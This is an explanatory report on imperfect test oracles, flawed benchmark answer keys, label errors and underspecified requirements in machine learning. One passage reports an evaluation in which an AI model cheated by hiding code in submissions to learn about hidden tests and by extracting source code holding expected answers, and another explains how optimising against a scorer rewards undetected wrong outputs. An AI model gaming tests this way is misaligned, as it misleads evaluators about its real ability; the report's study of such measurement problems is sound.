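With exact values for *s* and *c*, the formula recovers the true error rate of 0.1%. In practice, someone has to estimate them from a sample of outputs that have been checked more carefully, and a tiny mistake in *c* can badly distort the result. If *c* is really 0.989, the observed rate is 1.19%, and a correction that assumes 0.99 gives 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If *c* is really 0.991, the same correction gives a rate slightly below zero. Estimating *c* to within a tenth of a percentage point, with 95% confidence, would take about 38,000 outputs known to be right, and even that margin is as large as the true error rate.

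Edwards and colleagues give a medical example from an East African survey, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate study that compared the rapid test with a laboratory test, the rapid test detected 208 of 221 infected people and cleared 31 of 32 uninfected ones. Correcting for these errors gives a prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. The estimate is so imprecise because the test's false-positive rate was measured on only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. Without that false positive, the corrected prevalence would be nearly 6%, and with a second one it would be negative.

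A negative estimate shows that something is wrong with *s*, *c* or the sample, but some researchers round it up to zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction with *c* = 0.968 and sets the result to zero whenever the observed rate is below 3.2%, so observed rates of 0% and 3% give the same estimate.

The other source of instability is the denominator, *s* + *c* − 1. If it is zero, the oracle rejects right and wrong outputs equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about the error rate. If it is close to zero, the division magnifies any inaccuracy in *q* and *c*. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this denominator for the language model Mistral Large, which graded two other models' answers to biology questions. It was 0.382 on one model's answers and 0.094 on the other's, and the 95% interval for the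 second figure included zero. Dividing by 0.094 makes an inaccuracy in *q* about eleven times larger.

The grader was the same in both cases, so *s* and *c* depend on the model as well as the oracle. Measuring them once and reusing them for the next model saves a lot of labelling, but Fiedler found a comparison in which doing so led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate.

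When errors are rare, rechecking the rejected outputs is usually safer than relying on the formula. In the example above, a careful person could go through the 1,094 rejections, find the 95 real failures and report an error rate of 0.095%, close to the true rate of 0.1%. Rechecking in effect raises *c* to 1. It does not change *s*, because nobody rechecks the 98,906 accepted outputs, which include five wrong ones.

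### When nothing fails

If *c* = 1, the observed rate *q* is *s* × *e*, so the true rate *e* is *q* / *s*. A run of 2,995 tests without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, that the *observed* rate is at most 0.001. If the oracle catches only half of all errors (*s* = 0.5), the bound on the true rate is 0.002, and lowering it to 0.001 would take 5,990 tests without a failure.

With *s* = 0.2 the bound becomes 0.005, but if *s* is unknown there is no bound, because *s* might be zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated agents that carry out transactions for customers, makes this point about a language-model judge that caught roughly a fifth of the known failure patterns. Someone told only that the judge reported 0% failures cannot bound the true rate without independent data from people.

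With *c* = 0.99, even a flawless model would trigger about 30 false alarms in 2,995 tests, so this kind of test would almost never produce a clean run. Testers would have to recheck the rejections before they could claim anything.

### Faults in published answer keys

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an oracle, either an answer key or a set of automatic tests. If an answer key is wrong on 3% of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97%.

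Curtis Northcutt and colleagues showed in 2021 that label errors were pervasive in widely used test sets and could change which model ranked higher. A year earlier, in *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*, Liem and Panichella had run four well-known vision models on 50,000 labelled photographs from ImageNet. For 2,269 of the photographs, or 4.5%, none of the models had the recorded label among its five best guesses. A label is suspect when several good models fail to predict it, though some of these failures are surely the models' own mistakes. The 4.5% is therefore the share of labels worth rechecking, and the share that are wrong could be lower or higher.

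Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned the same suspicion into a statistical test for language-model benchmarks. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. On a sound item, stronger models should match the key more often than weaker ones. On a mislabelled item, they should often match it *less*. Land and Bikel model the probability of a match as

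*P* = *f* + (*d* − *f*) × σ(*a*(θ − *b*)),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* the item's difficulty, *a* how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, *f* the chance of a match for a very weak model, *d* the chance for a very strong one, and σ an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1. They fit each item twice, once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0, and flag it if the second fit is better.

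The test flagged 874 items. Of these, 81% were mislabelled or had no clear best answer according to the reference verdicts, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. GPT-5.4 produced the reference verdicts by combining the judgments of several strong models, so the 81% partly measures agreement between two methods that both use language models.

Land and Bikel read flagged items themselves and found that the errors had several sources. In some benchmarks, the "correct" answer is set by a construction rule, such as whether a response keeps to a required format, and the rule can favour the worse answer. One item is about business etiquette in Japan, and its reference answer is that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Other errors came unchanged from older benchmarks whose questions the newer ones reused.

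Estimated error rates for whole collections are often near 5%. *Jais 3* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects, contain errors. The developers of Jais 3, an Arabic language model, audited their own benchmarks and removed 3,634 of 69,168 items (5.3%). *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) describes corrections to 221 of 4,308 English questions (5.1%) before their translation into Korean. Rates varied widely between datasets in both projects. In the Korean project, they ranged from 0.1% for a set of reasoning problems to 13.4% for a set of questions from the web. The web questions had a high rate mainly because their acceptable answers were underspecified or went out of date. In the Arabic audit, rates ranged from 0.6% to 18.2%, with the highest in a medical benchmark. Language models reviewed the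 items in both projects.

Harder tasks have turned out to have worse keys. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs and feature requests from open-source Python projects. A model receives the description and writes a code change, and the benchmark runs hidden tests on it. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4%:

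- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution didn't need. For one problem, the tests imported a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a working solution with a different name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functionality that the description hadn't asked for.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

These percentages cover only the problems that o3 found hard. About 82 of those problems were flawed, or 16% of the full 500. A model that always wrote correct code but could not guess unstated details might score around 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so oracle mistakes could have accounted for much of the gap to 100%.

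OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and only those were reviewed thoroughly. In one review, software agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final judgment, classing 200 as broken. In a separate review, with five engineers per task, 249 were classed as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

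Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked too little, which let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, which leaves about 144 failures, so if 200 tasks were broken, the leading model must have passed at least 56 of them. Some of those passes may be correct solutions that happened to include an unstated detail, and others may be wrong solutions that the tests didn't catch. We therefore can't tell from the number of broken tasks alone whether the benchmark overstated or understated the model's ability.

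FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, has an oracle that ought to be much simpler. Mathematicians wrote the problems. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and another program compares that answer with the key. Yet Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. A month earlier, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a full human review would follow.

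Epoch AI had earlier arranged second reviews of a random subsample, which found errors in about 1 problem in 20, and at the original release it put the error rate at 7%. Because the subsample was random, the difference between 5% and 42% probably has more to do with what the reviewers could see than with biased selection. A typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so a reviewer who reads a plausible solution may well miss a flaw in it. The later count may also include smaller faults. An audit is itself an oracle, because it judges answer keys, so it has its own *s*.

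Correcting an answer key doesn't always change how models rank. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcements, reports that all scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar. This would be expected if a wrong key penalises every good model about equally. Someone who needed the error rates themselves would still need the corrected key.

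Most of these audits start from items where the models' answers were marked wrong, because faults are concentrated there. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark of questions about long documents, took its corrections from questions that one system answered confidently but scored zero on. It notes that the error rate of the whole set remains unmeasured. *Jais 3* likewise reports that its audit could not detect faults in items where all its selected models were marked correct. Audits of this kind reveal right outputs that the oracle rejected, so they are informative about *c* but much less so about *s*, which matters more for a safety claim.

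### When competent people disagree

This section has so far assumed that each output is either right or wrong. ImageNet, however, has separate labels for "laptop" and "notebook", and Liem and Panichella list eleven pairs of labels that are listed as synonyms in a dictionary database. Each image also has only one official label, even when it shows several objects. If two careful people choose different labels for the same photograph, an audit may have no mistake to find.

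The Bayes error, which no classifier can avoid, puts a number on this kind of disagreement. Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the share of competent labellers who would give label *y* to input *x*, and let the oracle be one of these labellers picked at random. The best a classifier can do is to give the most popular label, and the oracle will still reject it whenever it comes from the minority. With *O*ₚ(*x*) as the operational profile, the Bayes error is

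Σ *O*ₚ(*x*) × (1 − maxᵧ *P*(*y* | *x*)).

Suppose that 10% of the pictures at a feeder show a crow that could be either an American crow or a fish crow, two nearly identical species. For these pictures, 70% of birdwatchers say American, and they agree about all the others. The Bayes error is 10% × 30% = 3%, so no classifier can have a measured error rate below 3% in the long run, however large its training set. Asking three birdwatchers and taking the majority lowers this minimum to about 2.2%, but the majority can still be wrong about a crow.

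A crow belongs to one species or the other, and better evidence can settle which. The two species have different calls, so recording sound as well as pictures would reduce disagreement. More generally, Bensalem and colleagues say that better data collection can reduce the Bayes error but training cannot. Other tasks may have no single correct answer. For example, which of two chatbot answers is better can depend on what the reader likes.

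The number of label errors found in a dataset depends on the judge. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined 8,552 pairs of chatbot answers in which a person had marked the better one. A statistical filter picked out 450 suspicious pairs for language models to review. One model flagged 191 of these labels as wrong (2.2% of the whole set), at least two out of three models agreed on 118 (1.4%), and all three agreed on 38 (0.4%). The models differed mainly in their threshold for flagging a label.

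Land and Bikel suggest that items with no clear best answer may still be usable for training, where the noise averages out over many examples, but that they make poor test items because the benchmark treats each label as the truth.

### Errors that the model has learned from its labellers

A wrong label is most damaging when the model makes the same mistake. Suppose 3% of the labels in a test set of bird pictures are wrong. A model that names every bird correctly has a measured error rate of 3%, because the test rejects its answers on the mislabelled pictures. A model that repeats every labelling mistake and makes no others has a true error rate of 3% but a measured error rate of zero. For this second model *s* = 0, since the test accepts every wrong output it gives.

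The second model is an extreme case, but supervised learning pushes models towards it. Labellers' random slips give a model no pattern to learn, but if labellers regularly call young hawks "falcons", the model can learn to do the same. Test pictures held back from the same collection have the same wrong labels, so the test counts the model's mistake as correct.

Wrong labels may have inflated the benchmark score of at least one reward model, a type of model that predicts which of several answers people would prefer and that developers use to train chatbots. On items whose labels Land and Bikel had identified as wrong, the high-scoring Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the wrong label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. If Land and Bikel identified these labels correctly, the benchmark counted each agreement as a success when it was an error. The model may have seen some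 of the test items in training, because its data included 40 million preference pairs from public sources. Its developers may also have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. Land and Bikel say that the answers alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

A related problem with coding benchmarks is that a model may have already seen the answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company's auditors had judged almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. The code may have deserved to pass, but a pass that depends on having seen the answer is weak evidence that the model would pass on a new problem.

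### Optimising a model against its scorer

Developers often use an oracle to improve a model as well as to measure it. They reward the model for outputs that the oracle accepts, or let it retry until the oracle accepts one. This lowers *s* even if the oracle never changes.

Suppose that a model's outputs are right 60% of the time, wrong in a way that the oracle detects 38% of the time, and wrong in a way that it misses 2% of the time. Then *s* = 38/40 = 0.95, and let *c* = 1. If the model retries until the oracle accepts an output, 60 of every 62 accepted outputs are right and 2 are wrong. The true error rate has fallen from 40% to 3.2%, but the observed rate is zero and *s* has fallen from 0.95 to 0, because the only wrong outputs left are those that the oracle cannot detect. Anyone who applied the correction with the old value of *s* would conclude that the model makes no errors.

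Oracle mistakes can distort the measured error rate much more on hard tasks. If the model finds a right answer once in 1,000 attempts and a wrong answer that the oracle accepts once in 100, then ten out of every eleven accepted outputs are wrong. Training that rewards acceptance can make this worse, because it reinforces wrong answers far more often than right ones. In the extreme case, a sorting program that always returns an empty list would earn a high reward if the reward depended only on the order test.

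A recent evaluation shows how much can depend on such outputs. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows as cheating. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer.

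The estimate depends on how METR scores these attempts:

- If they count as failures, which is METR's standard method, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards them, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Several of the most informative long tasks then have no data left.
- If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

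The first option, counting cheating as failure, is the natural one for an error rate, because nobody who needed the task done would accept an answer obtained by cheating. As a measure of ability it may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. It also counts any cheating that METR did not detect as a success. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

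## Why is it hard to state the right output for every input?

Developers can correct an answer key only if somebody knows the right answers. For a few thousand test items, a person can supply them one at a time. A specification also has to cover inputs that nobody has looked at, and the most direct way to write one is to state the acceptable output separately for each input. This report calls the result a *point-based specification*, which is a description rather than an established term. The nearest established term is "data as specification", which Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) use in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* for neural-network specifications that cover only the surroundings of individual data points.

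The simplified reverse-thrust specification is point-based and complete, with one line for "pulses" and one for "no pulses". But Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, considers a complete list of correct outputs infeasible for all but the most trivial uses of machine learning. Three separate obstacles make such a list hard to write: there are too many inputs to list, nobody can define the concept in terms of the inputs, and the written account of what people need may be incomplete or wrong.

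### Too many inputs, and no formula

A black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Labelling them all at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years, and a real camera picture is in colour and has far more pixels. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report on aircraft systems, treats the impossibility of sampling every input as an inherent limit of machine learning.

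The number of inputs would matter much less if there were a rule for the right output. A sorting program has infinitely many possible inputs, but for each one, the right output is the one that is in order and is a rearrangement of the input. We have to list the right outputs one by one only when there is no such rule, as with pictures of people or birds.

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that people who define such a concept tend to replace one term with supposedly more primitive ones "without ever reaching a fixed point". For example, a pedestrian might be defined as a person on foot in or near a road, and a person on foot as someone who has legs and is usually upright. A program would eventually need a definition in terms of pixel values, and any short rule about pixels quickly goes wrong. "A dark shape at least twice as tall as it is wide" includes bollards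 and leaves out a man bending down to tie his shoe.

According to Burton, the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves engineers to decide which characteristics make something a pedestrian, from what distance the system must detect one, and how much of the person may be hidden. They also have to decide how many misclassifications in a row the car can tolerate before it does something unsafe. Engineers can specify the distance and the number of misclassifications numerically, but they can't define a pedestrian that way.

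People manage without such definitions, which is partly why nobody has written them. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022), a research roadmap from a British programme on autonomous systems, cites the Highway Code's advice that overtaking drivers should "move back to the left as soon as you can but do not cut ...". Learner drivers find out what counts as cutting in by discussing special cases with an instructor. The roadmap also notes that medical experts have not codified what they know about interpreting scans.

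### From a need to a set of label rules

Even a concept that everyone can apply may be the wrong one to specify. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who devised the reverse-thrust example, gave a condition that a specification has to meet, which Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, write as

*D*, *S* ⊨ *R*.

Here *D* stands for the domain assumptions (Easterbrook's domain properties), *S* for the specification and *R* for the requirement. The symbol ⊨ means that *R* holds whenever *D* and *S* both hold. In *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, Neogi (2024) sets the same condition for learned components in aircraft. She asks engineers to check the component, check the domain assumptions, and check that the two together have the right effect.

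As at Warsaw, the condition guarantees nothing where *D* is false. If *D* contradicts itself, the condition holds for any specification whatever.

Suppose that a company is building a pedestrian detector for a car that brakes automatically:

- Need: the car does not hurt people in the road or the people inside it.
- Requirement (*R*): the car stops before it reaches anyone in its path, and does not brake hard without cause.
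- Domain assumptions (*D*): the car can stop within 40 metres, and anyone within 50 metres appears at least 60 pixels tall in the camera picture.
- Specification (*S*): the detector draws a box around every person at least 60 pixels tall, and draws no other boxes. Conventional software then applies the brakes if a box is in the car's path.

The specification still contains the word "person". The company can't define it in pixels, so it pays annotators to label pictures and gives them three rules:

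1. Draw a box around every human figure that is standing, walking or running.
2. Ignore figures less than 60 pixels tall.
3. Treat everything outside the boxes as background.

None of these rules covers people who are sitting, such as wheelchair users. Under rule 3, anything left unboxed becomes background, so annotators who follow the rules label wheelchair users as background. If the company had dropped rule 3 and let annotators use their own judgment, some would have boxed wheelchair users and others wouldn't have, so the labels would have been inconsistent instead of consistently wrong.

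Rule 1 also has an error. The polished back of a lorry may reflect somebody walking on the pavement. The reflection is a walking human figure, so the annotators put a box around it. A detector that learns this will make the car brake for a person who isn't there.

Finally, one of the domain assumptions is false. In a simple model of a camera, a person's height in the picture is *f* × *H* / *Z*, where *H* is their real height, *Z* their distance and *f* a constant of the camera. With *f* = 1,800 pixels, an adult 1.7 metres tall appears 61 pixels tall at 50 metres, as the company assumed. A child 0.9 metres tall appears only 32 pixels tall there and doesn't reach 60 pixels until 27 metres away, but the car needs up to 40 metres to stop. The car can therefore hit the child even if the annotators' labels match the specification exactly.

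### An oracle that follows the rules

The company now tests its detector with an oracle that compares the detector's boxes with the labels. The annotators made no mistakes, so the oracle is perfect relative to the rules.

| What the camera sees | Output the oracle accepts | Output people need |
|---|---|---|
| A wheelchair user crossing 20 metres ahead | No box | Box |
| A pedestrian's reflection on a lorry | Box | No box |
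| A 0.9-metre child crossing 35 metres ahead | No box | Box |

In all three situations the oracle accepts the dangerous output and rejects the safe one. Improving the detector to recognise wheelchair users would raise its measured error rate.

Suppose that one picture in 500 shows a wheelchair user in the road, and that a detector following the label rules exactly gets all of these pictures wrong. Its true error rate, measured against what it is needed to detect, is then at least 0.2%. It still passes all 2,995 tests, because the test labels follow the same rules. That result would normally support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most 0.1%, but here the claim holds only for errors measured against the label rules. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), which is about AI-assisted code review, describes the general case, in which the specification is wrong and the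 checking pipeline "confirms the wrong thing".

The repairs differ too. The company can add a rule for wheelchair users and rewrite the rule that covers reflections. It could lower the 60-pixel threshold to cover the child, but a figure 32 pixels tall may be too blurred for the detector to recognise. In that case, the company may have to fit a better camera or limit the car's speed.

### Searching for the gaps

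Bennaceur and colleagues look for faults like these by testing against the requirement instead of the labels. They study an automated braking system in a driving simulator, where a computer can check directly whether the car endangered someone. A grammar defines the permitted combinations of people, surroundings and behaviour, and an evolutionary algorithm uses it to generate scenarios in which the car might fail. The search found cases where the car did not brake properly for children, who look small to the camera, for pedestrians crossing from left to right, and in bad weather.

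After a failure, the developers can change the system, refine the requirement, or revise the domain assumptions. Revising the assumptions takes little work and is easy to abuse. If the company with the pedestrian detector declared that children never go near the road, *D*, *S* ⊨ *R* could hold again without any change to the car or the street. Bennaceur and colleagues guard against unrealistic results by passing on only failures within explicit limits on what the system should handle, but somebody still has to choose those limits. They interpret a failure in extreme fog as a sign that the limits were poorly defined.

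The search also covers only what its grammar can express. The reported experiments varied the pedestrians' size, clothing and direction of travel, and the weather. They would not have revealed a missing rule for wheelchair users, because the simulated streets had no wheelchair users. Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that they can't claim to find every failure, and treat the grammar as something to extend as people notice what it lacks.

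Developers' accounts suggest that a lot of the intended specification is lost even before annotators get their instructions. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports 60- to 90-minute interviews with ten people who work on critical applications of machine learning, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries. Some said the data requirements were disconnected from how engineers actually choose data. One recalled an agreement to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. The sample was small and chosen for variety, so the study can show what the problem looks like but not how common it is.

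Many teams write requirements in terms of probability instead. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center derived 14 patterns from 770 requirements for missions and industrial projects with AI components (*Exploring Requirement Specification for Software that Learns*, 2024). They also collected requirements from the literature and from a NASA project on a neural network that helps an aircraft taxi, and most of these used probabilities. For example, a robot must identify rocks with 80% accuracy. This limits how often the robot may be wrong, but an oracle must still decide which answers are correct, and that requires someone to know what counts as a rock.

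### What the examples leave open

If nobody can write a rule for the right output, labelled examples have to specify it instead. Agogino and colleagues describe the data as encoding the lower-level requirements on a model's behaviour. In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) propose doing this deliberately, by treating the test data as the requirements specification. They point out that developers usually just assume that the pictures in use will be similar to those collected. They propose that the customer and developer first agree on the conditions the test data must represent. In their example, 40% of the data comes from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights, each with its own performance target. On fine days, the model must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles.

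That would have settled the question about rain and darkness. It leaves open the right output for any picture outside the set, and a very small case shows how much that is. Take pictures of ten pixels, each black or white. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible pictures. Suppose that annotators have labelled 900 of them "person" or "no person", without a single mistake. The other 124 have no label, and each could have either answer, so the number of functions that agree with all 900 labels is

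2¹²⁴ ≈ 2.1 × 10³⁷.

For any unlabelled picture, exactly half of these functions answer "person", so the 900 labels provide no information about it without a further assumption, such as that similar pictures usually have the same label. If the annotators label another 100 pictures as a test, 2²⁴ of the functions, nearly 17 million, pass it. Even with 1,023 labels, two functions remain, and they disagree about the last picture.

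Neogi lists as an open question whether engineers can extract an actionable specification from a data set. The count shows that they can't do so from the labels alone. They would also need an assumption about how labelled and unlabelled inputs are related. That assumption would become part of the specification and could be challenged, just as Bernot's hypotheses about a program under test can be.

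Training does not pick one of the 2¹²⁴ functions at random. The type of model and the optimisation algorithm make some functions more likely than others, which is why learned models can do well on new pictures. But nobody chose these tendencies to match what people need. Abeywickrama and colleagues warn of "shortcuts", where a medical system scores well by using irrelevant variables instead of signs of disease, as happened with attempts to detect COVID-19 in X-rays. Labelled scans can't rule out a shortcut that gives the right answer on all of them.

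### Fifty models from one data set

*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) summarises experiments, reported by Google researchers in 2021, that showed the effect in full-sized models. D'Amour and Heller use "underspecification" to mean the gap between the requirements that developers have in mind and those that their training and testing procedure enforces.

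The researchers trained fifty ResNet-50 image classifiers on the same data with the same procedure. The models differed only in the random seed, a number that determines a model's initial parameters and the order in which it processes the training pictures. All fifty scored almost the same on the standard ImageNet test. The researchers then tested them on photographs deliberately degraded by changes such as pixelation, motion blur and altered contrast. On some of these tests, the models' scores varied by orders of magnitude more than on the standard one. A model that did well with one type of degradation could do badly with another.

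The effect persisted in a larger model that had already trained on 300 million images, even when the researchers varied only the seed of the final stage of training. It also appeared in medical models. How well models detected diabetic eye disease in images from an unfamiliar type of camera varied with the seed more than the standard test suggested. In models that recognised skin conditions, overall accuracy was stable, but accuracy for particular skin types varied with the seed.

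These models are old, and the results don't show how much current models vary from one seed to another. But the reasoning behind the experiment doesn't depend on the models' age. If two functions pass the same test, the test can't show which one the developers have.

The degraded photographs are an easier case than the pedestrian because people agree on the right output, such as "robin" for a blurred photograph of a robin. The standard test didn't include such photographs, though the developers could have added them. D'Amour and Heller recommend writing down such requirements and running a stress test for each. This rules out many unwanted functions, but someone has to think of each requirement first.

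Later work in requirements engineering has tried to reduce underspecification by writing down what experts already know. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (Heyn, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes three workshops held by two Siemens engineers and two academic researchers. The workshops concerned a device that detects cooling faults in electric motors using sensors for vibration, surface temperature and magnetic flux. A broken fan blade makes a motor vibrate and can also reduce the airflow that cools it. If every vibrating motor in the training data has a cooling fault, the rule "vibration means a cooling fault" fits all the examples, but the engineers knew that some mechanical faults cause vibration without affecting the cooling.

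The group drew these causes and effects as a graph and derived requirements from it. The training data had to include motors that vibrate but cool properly, and the model was not to diagnose a cooling fault from vibration alone. The device also needed another sensor to measure the surrounding temperature, since hot surroundings can look like a fault. The engineers' assumptions in the graph also implied that vibration should not depend on the surrounding temperature, so a monitor could raise an alarm during operation if the two began to rise and fall together.

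All this adds information that more examples from the original collection could not have supplied. But Heyn and colleagues call their paper a vision and leave it to future research to measure whether requirements derived this way make models more robust. The method also relies on a few physical quantities with known causes. A graph of what makes a patch of pixels a pedestrian would have the same problem as a definition of a pedestrian.

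### When a metric replaces the requirement

Some requirements concern more than the right answer for one input. A city might require that a pedestrian detector work equally well for everyone. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) explains how developers turn such a requirement into something a computer can measure. Fairness and robustness are abstract ideas that nobody can observe directly, so developers use a proxy, which is something observable that they believe is related, such as accuracy on a particular data set. Their assumptions about how the proxy relates to the idea can be wrong in the same way as the domain assumptions about children.

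Suppose the detector finds 95% of adults and 85% of children, and its developers measure fairness by the gap between these rates, aiming for at most 2 percentage points. They could meet the target by raising the rate for children to 93% or by lowering the rate for adults to 87%. Both changes score equally well on this metric, although the second helps no child and puts adults in danger. Roth and colleagues use the term *specification overfitting* for cases where a system is optimized so heavily for the specified metrics that the underlying requirement or the system's main task suffers.

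To see how researchers handle this risk, they searched papers from major AI conferences and journals between 2018 and mid-2023 and analysed 74 that measured some property beyond performance on the main task. They kept the most cited papers from three groups: language, vision and other applications. Of the 74 papers, 62 also tried to improve the metric, and 48 examined how this affected other measures. Fifty-nine gave no advice on how developers should use the metric. Four recommended leaving the decision to an expert, and three recommended using the metric for debugging. Only one gave a concrete recommendation for using it to get a better system overall.

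These figures describe what researchers did and reported, not how often a system has improved on a metric while getting worse at meeting the requirement. Still, 48 papers include checks for side effects, which suggests that many researchers know about the risk, even if few have advice on it.

The law may soon give more weight to such metrics. Under the European Union's AI Act, a system that complies with official technical standards is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, though others can challenge this. Roth and colleagues argue that the Act rests on two unstated assumptions: that every requirement has a metric that measures it accurately, and that changing a system to satisfy the metric won't harm its overall performance. Lowering the detection rate for adults to 87% would violate the second assumption.

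### Is ordinary software any better specified?

Christian Kästner and colleagues, in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, reply to worries of this sort that ordinary software also has weak and wrong specifications. Kästner has suggested elsewhere that the learned model is best seen as a specification. *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) reports his view that this specification is based on training data, so the model's behaviour can be wrong even if the learning algorithm has no bugs. Whether a pedestrian detector is right would then be a question of validation, which nobody can automate for conventional software either.

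The reply has considerable support. *Perfect is the enemy of test oracle* (2023) notes that many frequently changing software systems have no specifications or outdated ones. Villamizar and colleagues state that most problems in software, with or without machine learning, come from poor requirements rather than faulty implementation, but they give no figures. Neogi argues that a few tests can support wide conclusions about physical parts but not about learned components. But she adapted the comparison from a 2007 National Research Council report on dependable software, so at least part of the complaint predates today's neural networks.

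How far the reply holds depends on the obstacle. It holds for wrongly captured needs. Programmers who wrote a conventional detector from the company's three label rules would also have missed wheelchair users, and the software at Warsaw contained no learned model. It also holds for the number of inputs, since sorting has infinitely many.

Ordinary software can also lack a written specification, but the comparison is less convincing when nobody can define the concept a model has to learn. In an undocumented payroll program, somebody still chose the rules in the code. An accountant can look at the line that multiplies overtime pay by 1.5 and say whether the figure is right. If it should be 1.75, a programmer can change it and use the structure of the code to work out what else the change affects. A pedestrian detector has no line of code for wheelchair users. Its developers can add pictures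 of them and retrain the model, and tests may show that it now finds most of them, but those results don't establish that it behaves as before on everything else. D'Amour and Heller's fifty models behaved differently on untested inputs even though nobody had changed the data.

Abeywickrama and colleagues take a position between the two. They say that other systems are also difficult to specify, but that autonomous systems make the difficulties worse because they run for a long time in surroundings that designers can't fully anticipate. This seems right, but how much worse depends on the software used for comparison. A learned model that recommends films may replace a program that never had an adequate specification. In civil aviation, by contrast, engineers have to trace software back to its requirements, and Agogino and colleagues report that engineers cannot readily trace requirements to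 data for functions such as perception.

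## What can formal verification prove from labelled points?

Research on neural-network verification usually assumes that inputs very close to a labelled example should get the same answer as that example. Each label then applies to a small region around its point, and a program can sometimes prove that a network gives one answer throughout that region.

### The same answer nearby

Goodloe gives the usual definition. A network *N* is *locally robust* at an input *x*₀, within a distance δ, if

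for all *x* with ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ δ, *N*(*x*) = *N*(*x*₀).

A common way to measure the distance is the maximum norm, which is the largest change in any single input. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, δ = 8/255 lets each pixel independently become lighter or darker by up to about 3% of the full range. Goodloe thinks local robustness attracts so much research partly because it is one of the few properties of such networks that anyone can state as an actionable specification.

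The formula refers only to the network's outputs, so it can hold where the network is wrong. If a pedestrian detector misses a wheelchair user in one picture and in every picture within δ of it, the detector is locally robust at that picture. A network that outputs "cardinal" for every input is locally robust everywhere, for any δ.

Putting the recorded label *y*₀ in place of *N*(*x*₀) gives a stronger specification:

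for all *x* with ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ δ, *N*(*x*) = *y*₀.

The network that always answers "cardinal" now fails on every hummingbird. But the proof depends on the label. If the annotators' rules count wheelchair users as background, a successful proof shows that the detector misses the wheelchair user in the labelled picture and in all the pictures near it.

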